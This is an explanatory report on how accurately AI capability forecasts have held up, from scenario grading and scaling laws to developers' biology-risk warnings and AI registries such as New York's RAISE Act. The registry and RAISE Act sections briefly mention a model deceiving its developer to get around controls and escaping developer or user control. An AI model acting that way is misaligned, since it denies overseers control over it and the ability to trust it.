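Making a virus takes more than doing well on a written test. In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building one. Half could use AI models, and the other half could use only the rest of the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core steps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The novices with AI did slightly better at most of the individual tasks. The test result came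 years sooner than experts expected, but the practical help that mid-2025 models gave novices was too small for this trial to detect.

### Scenarios marked line by line

Some forecasters write narrative scenarios instead of answering survey questions. A scenario covers more topics than a survey does, but whoever scores it has to decide which sentences count as predictions.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose accuracy about technology impressed Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year forecast. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, marking 19 as right, nine as partly right or ambiguous, and seven as wrong. The share graded fully right fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition. He judged Kokotajlo more accurate about technical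 matters than about society and, if anything, too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

One of the worst errors was about adoption. Kokotajlo predicted that by 2024 the excitement would be fading and chatbots would already have most of the users they were going to get. Instead, ChatGPT's weekly users quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025.

Kokotajlo and several co-authors published a more detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. They marked its first predictions themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For anything with a number attached, they calculated a pace:

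Pace = time the scenario allowed for a change ÷ time the change actually took

If the scenario has a score rising ten points in six months and the rise takes nine months, the pace is 67%. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Most of the predictions without numbers were judged to be on schedule.

The 65% figure is an average across categories such as computing power, revenue and test scores. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would have dominated the result. Averaging by category is therefore reasonable, though it lowers the figure by up to 19 percentage points.

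The clearest example of a forecast coming too early was in programming. *AI 2027* predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best scored 74.5%. Another programming measure, the length of task that a model can finish 80% of the time, was growing at 104% of the pace that the forecasters' model should have produced, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they published. That graph contained an error, but it was the only version readers saw in 2025.

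OpenAI's revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, more than the 18 billion in the scenario. The company reached a valuation of 500 billion dollars in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

Some dangerous abilities arrived on or ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their precautions against help with biological weapons, as the scenario implied. In the scenario, an AI nearly as good as the best human hackers appears in early 2027, and its developer decides not to release it to the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, with restricted access, in April 2026. The hacking ability therefore came most of a year early, although the general programming scores expected to come first had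 been late.

The forecasters graded the scenario again in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. Progress may have sped up, but they had also dropped some older predictions, including those about mid-2025 test scores, where the scenario had done badly. Their largest error by then was about how much the public would worry about AI, although they suspect they chose a poor measure of it. They also conceded that the Chinese government had not yet brought the country's AI companies together into a national project, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026.

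Other assessments of the same scenario differ. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, judged progress to be "roughly one month behind" the scenario. Since the scenario had been published about six months earlier, that would mean progress at more than 80% of the predicted pace.

The 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is harder to grade because its main prediction, human-level AI by 2027, isn't due yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade. Most of the experts the British government had consulted a year before the essay were also too pessimistic about these models.

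### The State of AI predictions

Since 2018, each edition of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* has ended with predictions for the next 12 months, which the next edition grades. These predictions can be shown to be wrong, whereas a scenario can always be defended as only one possible future. The State of AI Report (2026) lists 31 hits, eight partial successes and 20 misses among 59 predictions up to July 2026. The hit rate is 53%, or 59% if each partial success counts as half a hit.

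The predictions made in 2025 did worse, with two hits, five partial successes and three misses, and they lower the overall precision to 48%. When they came out, *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025) remarked that they "mostly seem like matters of course". One was that AI agents would make more than 5% of a large retailer's online purchases. Feeling sure that a development is coming is evidently a poor guide to whether it will come within a year.

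The report attributes its misses to "timing, more than direction". In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The next edition marked this as a miss, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. These misses came from expecting developments too soon, the opposite of the error in Steinhardt's contest.

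Counting partial successes as half, predictions about products, adoption and company behaviour scored 75%, and those about research scored 63%. This doesn't fit the idea that technology is easier to predict than its use, but there were only ten predictions in the first group and 16 in the second, so the difference may be due to chance. Predictions about investment and geopolitics, where the outcome often depended on a few people closing a deal, scored 38%.

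The people who write the report also grade it, but they publish a reason for each verdict and never change the original wording, so their record is easier to challenge than most.

### Whether the errors lean one way

A common summary is that AI passes tests sooner than people expect and changes society later than they expect. Fifteen forecasts of test or exam results can be compared directly: four from Steinhardt's contest, four from the tournament, five from the AI Digest, one from the virology study and one from *AI 2027*. In the table, "close" means within three percentage points, or the equivalent on RE-Bench.

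| When people made the forecast | Better than forecast | Close | Worse than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| December 2024–April 2025 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The earlier forecasts erred heavily towards caution, but MATH and MMLU appear in both contests, so the six surprises are not independent. The later forecasts erred only slightly in that direction. Forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, or the later questions may have attracted people who expected fast progress. The virology study counts against the first explanation, because its experts were as badly wrong in 2025 as Steinhardt's contestants had been in 2021.

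Forecasts also tend to be too low partly because test scores have a limited range. If a model scores 7% when the forecast is made, later scores can be far above the forecast but not far below it, while a starting score of 72% leaves little room to exceed the forecast. Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified started from a score of about 72%, and both were too high.

The second half of the summary, that social effects come later than forecast, is only partly right. Public concern about AI grew more slowly than the AI Digest's entrants or *AI 2027* predicted. But revenue beat both forecasts, and Kokotajlo was wrong to expect chatbots to run short of new users. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, says in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she was somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she calls "the reverse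 of the conventional wisdom".

The 2016 survey suggests a different dividing line, between software and physical tasks. Researchers expected 20 of its 32 milestones within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Most of those that needed only a computer arrived in time, but folding laundry and assembling LEGO did not. The malicious uses that experts listed between 2018 and 2023 divide in the same way. For example, voice cloning has arrived, but exploding cleaning robots have not.

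Memorable cases distort this picture. People retell the forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis and the virology test because they were so wrong, while the FrontierMath forecast, which was off by less than one percentage point, is rarely mentioned. Picking six milestones from a list of 32 allows the same bias, which scoring every question in a contest avoids.

Assessments of long-range forecasts are biased because, as of December 2026, the only errors visible in forecasts for dates such as 2050 are milestones that arrived early. The 2016 survey put an AI-written bestseller in about 2049, and if that takes until 2070, nobody will be able to record the error until after 2049. The Putnam and Millennium results are very large errors, but they can't show that researchers' long-range forecasts are too cautious on average.

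Short-term forecasts don't have this bias, but there are still few of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models, lists a shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It adds that scores on leading tests often reach their ceiling within two years, so forecasters seldom predict results on the same test for long enough to learn how wrong their last prediction was.

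Correcting dated forecasts by a simple rule can mislead, as the revisions to *AI 2027* show. During 2025, as progress fell behind the scenario, AI Futures Project pushed back its forecasts for later milestones. Early in 2026 it reversed direction. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's February assessment put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace. An official who stretched the whole scenario to match would have expected the near-expert hacker in early 2028, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after that assessment.

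## Whether developers foresee a model's dangerous abilities before testing it

The biologists who misjudged the virology test were forecasting an ability that a model inside OpenAI may already have had. The UK government wrote in its October 2023 paper on future risks that people at AI companies "may have more certainty about timescales and capabilities of their next generation", while outsiders would continue to find monitoring difficult. But it also said that even the people who build these systems can't fully explain how they work or be certain what will come next.

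Developers know some things that outsiders have to guess, such as how much computing power they will use and what they have changed in the training method. It is less clear how much this helps them predict the finished model's abilities, or whether any of those abilities will be dangerous.

### Predicting the average

During pretraining, the main stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error on each token, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives a loss of 0.11. Developers average the loss over text that the model has not seen.

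The average falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, along a curve known as a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it in this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

In the formula L = aC^b + c, L is the loss and C is the amount of computation. Developers estimate the constants a, b and c from small models. The exponent b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation they used. If b were −0.05, for example, using ten times as much computation would reduce the first term by about 11%, and each further 11% reduction would require another tenfold increase.

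OpenAI used this curve to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, extrapolating from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The prediction was very accurate. Before training ended, OpenAI also registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was again very accurate. It says the other five predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

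Few forecasts of AI have been so precise, and the people who made these had data that nobody outside the company had. But the forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems. The method extrapolates from the success rates of small models, so it works only on problems those models occasionally solve. It can predict how much better a model will get at something its predecessors could sometimes do, but it can't predict skills they lacked altogether, which a safety official would worry about most.

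### A trend that reversed

Developers can also extrapolate a trend correctly and still make a wrong prediction. OpenAI gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a test on which larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. The test asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a man has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and he takes the bet and wins. The right answer is that he shouldn't have taken it, because he could expect to lose money.

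In one test, a model judges whether bets were good after seeing several solved examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all of these examples the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so a model can conclude that it only has to check who won. Larger models seem to have made this mistake more consistently. GPT-4 did much better, although the trend suggested it would do worse still. OpenAI reported this as evidence that some abilities remain hard to predict.

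The reversal was harmless, but a similar one in a safety test could matter a great deal. If three successive models get worse at planning a cyberattack, a developer can't safely assume that the fourth will be even worse.

### Skills that seem to arrive suddenly

A year before GPT-4, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that this mixture of predictable averages and unpredictable skills was typical of large models. They compared it to the weather, where forecasters know roughly how warm a summer will be but much less about a particular day in July. A model's loss is an average over an enormous range of text, so any one skill affects it very little.

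Their clearest example is adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than six billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Another example is MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects on which Steinhardt's forecasters also had to predict scores. The smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher did little better than guessing on it, while the full version scored 60%.

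Ganguli and colleagues add that developers may not know about an ability even after training a model, because nobody has entered the prompt that would reveal it. For example, a games company adapted GPT-3 to run fantasy adventures, and players found they could get it to discuss almost anything. To show how a harmful use can develop unnoticed, the researchers asked Anthropic's models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. The models had not been trained for this task, and the researchers strongly opposed using language models for it.

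Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to do well on MMLU, but Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model trained on more data, needed only 70 billion.

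GPT-3's developers underestimated their own method. The model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different type of model. Google later built PaLM to the same general design as GPT-3, and its largest version, trained with roughly eight times as much computation, passed the test. A safety team that had trusted the developers' explanation would have ruled out an ability that was one or two model generations away.

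### How a steady gain can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose that a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets a point only if every digit is right. If the digits are independent, its chance of success is:

Chance that the whole answer is right = (chance that each digit is right)^(number of digits)

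The table shows what happens as the model improves by the same amount each time:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

A researcher who counts wrong digits sees steady progress from the start, but one who gives marks only for fully correct answers sees almost nothing for three rows and then a leap. A short test hides the early progress further, because a model that is right 0.6% of the time will usually score zero on 100 questions. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes that all-or-nothing marking treats an answer with one wrong digit the same as one that is out by a billion.

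The same formula makes GPT-3's progress in addition look less abrupt. For three-digit answers, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. That is still a large improvement, but an engineer measuring individual digits would have seen it coming much earlier.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit, scores rose smoothly with model size, and when they set more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two marking schemes, neither of which gave partial credit. They also produced apparent leaps in image models by marking them more harshly.

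Wei and his colleagues had partly anticipated this. They agreed that strict marking could hide gradual gains, and found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even while the scores stayed flat. But the improving loss didn't let them predict when the scores would rise. They also pointed to sudden gains on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get every digit of a long answer right.

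Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. It reports that on two sets of exam questions, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even on the continuous measures that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained copies of small models that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, the copies fell into separate groups, some much better than others, and the gap remained even on a measure without a cut-off. If large models behave this way, the outcome would depend partly on chance, and a developer couldn't know it before training.

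Many tests of dangerous knowledge are multiple-choice. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), scores on such tests are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. A model can give steadily more probability to the right answer and still get the question wrong, because it also gives more to one of the wrong answers.

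Stanford HAI went too far in concluding from the mirage argument that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable". Partial credit helps predict an ability only if somebody has already written a test for it and given that test to earlier models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the more cautious view that better measures smooth out some of the jumps but not others.

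### Attacks are all or nothing

Even if every jump in scores came from all-or-nothing marking, people defending a computer network would have little reason to relax. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps may get nothing, so this kind of marking is a fair measure of harm, though a poor measure of progress.

The Last Ones, a British simulation, has 32 steps. An AI system that couldn't retry and had a 90% chance of completing each step would finish 3% of the time. With a 95% chance on each step it would finish 19% of the time, and with a 99% chance, 72% of the time. A gain of nine percentage points on each step would turn a system that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. Real agents can retry, so these figures are only an illustration.

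A developer that records only whether its models complete an attack will see a series of failures and then a success. If it also records how many steps each model completes, and how reliably, it may notice the danger one model generation earlier. To get that warning, it has to choose the measure in advance and test for the right attack.

### GPT-2 and the uses OpenAI feared

Developers began predicting misuse before they began predicting test scores. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

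OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers had found that readers considered the model's text fairly credible, and that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Two graduate students had also built a similar model and published it in August, so withholding the original offered little protection by then.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm, at least as far as anyone knows, but it predicted well what people would do with text generators. By 2023, more than four years after the announcement, criminals had tools made for writing fraudulent emails. OpenAI predicted the right uses but expected them from too early a model, the same kind of timing error that other forecasters made with chips and deepfakes.

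OpenAI had already built and tried GPT-2 when it issued the warning, so it was predicting how other people would use the model rather than what the model could do. It had no special information about such uses. The experts who had met in Oxford two years earlier foresaw several of them without having the model.

The staged release still had some value because it gave researchers nine months to study smaller versions, and OpenAI could have stopped the release if they had found serious abuse. But researchers could find only the dangers that the smaller versions shared with the full model. Ganguli and colleagues later warned that harmful abilities might appear in large models but not in small ones.

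### The biology warnings of 2025

In 2025, two companies made predictions much closer to what an official would want. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons. Three months later it applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4, including filters against requests for help with biological weapons and tighter security around the model's parameters.

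OpenAI said in February that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In June it said it expected upcoming models to reach the "high" level for biology in its risk framework. In July it assigned that level to its next major product, ChatGPT agent, as a precaution.

Both companies correctly predicted their next step three to five months ahead. Outsiders did worse, both in the virology survey and in the AI Digest's forecasts of OpenAI's biology rating. This difference is the best evidence for the British claim that developers know more than outsiders do about the next generation of models.

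This evidence is limited because each company was forecasting its own decision. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule out the danger, though it had not established that the danger existed. OpenAI likewise had no definitive evidence that its agent could help a novice do severe harm. The companies correctly predicted their own uncertainty, but nobody has confirmed the danger itself. Active Site's laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit from AI for novices.

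It is also unclear how far ahead the companies were looking. In June OpenAI was a month from launching its agent and had probably tested some version of it, so its warning was probably based partly on test results. The February statements are more impressive, although the companies may have had early versions of the next models by then too.

The companies had been testing models for biological risk since at least 2023, so each new result extended a known trend. Hacking seems to have gone differently, since Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview's skill at it as a side effect of better coding and reasoning. Developers can apparently foresee a danger in their next model if they have been measuring it in earlier ones, but there is much less evidence that they can identify dangers they haven't been measuring.

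### The fall in OpenAI's loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress.

Two days later the evaluation group METR published an analysis of the figures, which cover 13 models and come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

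A straight-line forecast from the first three years would have put the fall in loss over the next nine months at less than 0.02. At the new rate, the loss fell by almost 0.12. The forecast would have been badly wrong even though the trend had held for years and loss is the measure that scaling laws are supposed to predict best.

This is consistent with the scaling law, which relates loss to computation for a given training method. METR's line relates loss to dates, so extending it also assumes that the company will keep adding computing power and improving its methods at the same rate. OpenAI's engineers knew their plans for both, but outsiders mostly didn't.

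However, a LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information explains most of the break. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements, and then trained larger models on computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation, not a proven one. If it is correct, the company could have foreseen the break, and the loss may return to a slower decline once the backlog is used up. But if AI is now speeding up the research itself, the loss could keep falling quickly. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

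The figures may also exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss. It also admits that the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve.

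### Loss and danger

Pretraining loss is a poor guide to danger, even when a developer predicts it correctly. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. In 2025, o3 matched a top team of virologists. Anyone at OpenAI who had judged its biological risk by pretraining loss would have expected it to be about as capable as GPT-4o.

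Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In those years AI learned to reason at length and agents began to finish long programming tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models. Abilities had therefore begun to improve faster before most of the fall in loss.

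In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much of the improvement in models' capabilities doesn't show up in their loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose about half as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (likely range 35–75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models. If it does, a company that forecast its model's loss perfectly would still miss around half of the improvement.

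Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of Ganguli's co-authors, responded to OpenAI by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

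Researchers also can't tell from a model's loss which abilities to expect. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and nearly three years at the earlier rate. OpenAI has given a loss level and, in effect, a range of dates, but it hasn't named an ability that an official could test for. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level. OpenAI's own researchers hadn't expected their model to solve a Millennium problem, although they had the loss curve.

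### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Officials who ask developers what is coming also have to consider the developers' incentives. The UK government noted in 2023 that many people who said human-level AI was imminent had a commercial interest in it. A reputation for powerful models attracts investors, as well as users whose data can improve the next model. The government thought these incentives were highly likely to affect what people in the industry said, both in private and in public.

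A warning of danger can also serve as advertising, since a model that might help make a weapon must be very capable. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it held back GPT-2. That suspicion is reasonable, but it explains the warnings of 2025 less well, because Anthropic followed its warning with safeguards that cost money to run and sometimes block harmless questions from paying customers. A warning that costs a company money is more believable than one that only produces headlines, though the company could still be wrong.

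The reasons to keep quiet may be stronger, and outsiders find silence harder to detect. In 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training computation and data, citing competition as well as safety. Pachocki acknowledges that deciding to publish the loss figures took some thought, because they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher outside the company, welcomed them as "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). People had argued for years about whether pretraining had stopped producing gains, and OpenAI had a graph that would have informed the argument.

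When one company discloses its figures, others may feel pressure to do the same. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and Anthropic did so on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI. But companies choose what to disclose and when, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released their curves while arguing for particular ways of pacing AI development. A company may be less willing to publish a curve that makes it look reckless or behind.

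Developers find it harder to exaggerate a model's abilities or stay silent about them when they have recorded predictions in advance. In 2023, OpenAI's engineers recorded GPT-4's expected programming scores before training ended, then published one of the predictions they got wrong. The company said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before training later large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. But the loss record it published in 2026 mostly describes models it had already trained. Advance predictions for hacking or biology, with a named test, an expected score and a range, would let outsiders check whether developers know more about their next model than others do or only learn about it sooner.

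## The registries and pre-release checks in force or proposed

No law required OpenAI to record its predictions for GPT-4's programming scores. Since then, several governments have started to demand information from the developers of the most powerful models, and there are proposals to demand more. Few of these schemes require developers to predict what their next models will be able to do.

Some schemes collect company names, some collect descriptions of models, and some collect test results. An official can use a list of companies to see whom to contact and a list of models to see which ones exist, but needs test results to find out what a model can do.

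| Scheme | Who reports | Trigger | What they disclose | When | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National registry, proposed in 2024 | Developers | Training with at least 10^26 operations, or one of three other thresholds | The model's size, data, computing power, functions and test results | Before public release | Fine the developer, and penalise businesses that use unregistered models |
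| New York registration, from January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | Before developing, deploying or operating the model in the state | Fine the developer $1,000 a day |
| New York transparency report, from January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Before or at deployment | Sue large developers for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
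| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | As for New York's report | As for New York's report | The same report | Before or at deployment | Sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Training with more than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of knowing that the model will | Evaluate the model, restrict its sale and fine the provider |
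| American testing agreements | Companies that choose to sign | The agreement itself | Access to the model | Before and after release | Advise the developer |

A threshold of 10^26 is 100 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold, which no model had met when McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024.

### Registering the model

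McKernon and colleagues would require a developer to register any model that crosses one of four lines:

- 10^26 operations in training
- 10^14 tokens of training data
- 10^12 parameters active while the model runs
- 10^23 operations, if the developer trained the model mainly on data about a high-risk field, or if somebody has shown that it makes dangerous work in that field easier

The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, hacking, and AI that copies or improves itself. The last threshold is a thousand times lower than the first because a specialised model can be small and still dangerous. But McKernon and colleagues wouldn't require developers to run any particular test. If nobody had checked whether a small general-purpose model could write malware, its developer would have no reason to register it.

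Developers release many variants of each model, so the proposal would let them group similar ones into a "family" and give full details only for the most capable. A new variant would need a full entry if it used, for example, 20% more computing power than the previous best, or scored 20% higher on a test of a dangerous ability. After two years the developer would have to start a new family, because better training methods can make a model of the same size far more capable.

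Other industries often register products much earlier. American companies must register new drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacturing them, and nuclear facilities must register at the design stage. McKernon and colleagues accept that an AI model can do harm before release, for instance if its developer loses control of it during testing or somebody steals its parameters. They still chose public release as the deadline because a developer can't describe an unfinished model accurately, some models never reach the public, and earlier registration would need a much larger government operation.

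The proposal relies mainly on customers to enforce the rules. A business would have to check that any qualifying model it used was registered, much as American employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Developers who failed to register would also pay a percentage of their annual turnover.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) develops this idea. Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, co-wrote the 2024 proposal and had first suggested a registry with two colleagues in July 2023. She sets the threshold just above the size of the largest existing model because the government's knowledge ends there. She does not claim that danger begins at that size. Setting the first threshold therefore requires much less forecasting, since officials need to know how large existing models are but not how large a dangerous one would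 be. Hadfield allows that smaller models may need regulation later.

Hadfield also proposes that developers disclose "what the developer knows about the model's capabilities and risks", confidentially and only to the government. This would cover more than test scores.

If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that its competitors had not tested for, the government could then suspend the registration of the models concerned, and their business customers would have to stop using them. For this to work quickly, customers' software might need to check a model's registration every time it sent a request. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check too. Suspension would do little to stop criminals from using a model they had already downloaded, because they wouldn't check.

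Hadfield proposes a register of AI agents, so that anyone an agent harms or cheats can find the person or company responsible. Her related proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a market in regulation. The government would set a required outcome, for example that a model must not make building a biological weapon any easier than existing tools do. Private firms licensed by the government would devise and run the tests, and developers would choose among these firms. Officials wouldn't have to design the tests, but they would still need a list of dangers to decide which outcomes to specify.

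### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by that date through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the portal.

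The law's registration section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a company to give its names, its addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if these details change materially or the model gets a new owner. The section does not require a description of any model, so a company could register in December 2026 and release several new models before its next filing without adding anything about them to the register.

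The law forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. A company meets this condition by filing its details and paying its share of the office's costs, however dangerous its model is, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes a developer "large".

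Officials learn more from the other duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In it, a company explains how it defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches one. The company sets these thresholds itself, but the attorney general can sue if it doesn't follow its framework. This gives legal force to the kind of "if-then" commitment that Bengio and colleagues wanted from companies.

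A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The public and the state may therefore get this information only on the day of release.

Every three months, large developers must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. This duty has attracted less attention than the portal, but it is a more promising source of early warning. If staff used a model for six months before its launch, DIGIT could receive two summaries before the public knew about the model. But a summary may leave out the details that would worry an expert, and the developer can ask for a different reasonable schedule.

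Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened or learning enough to believe it has. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after somebody steals a model or its developer loses control of it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

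The Act covers only some of the harms AI can cause. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Expert lists named similar dangers years ago. A company may also have a defence if its model causes a kind of disaster that nobody had predicted, because the definition covers only "foreseeable" risks.

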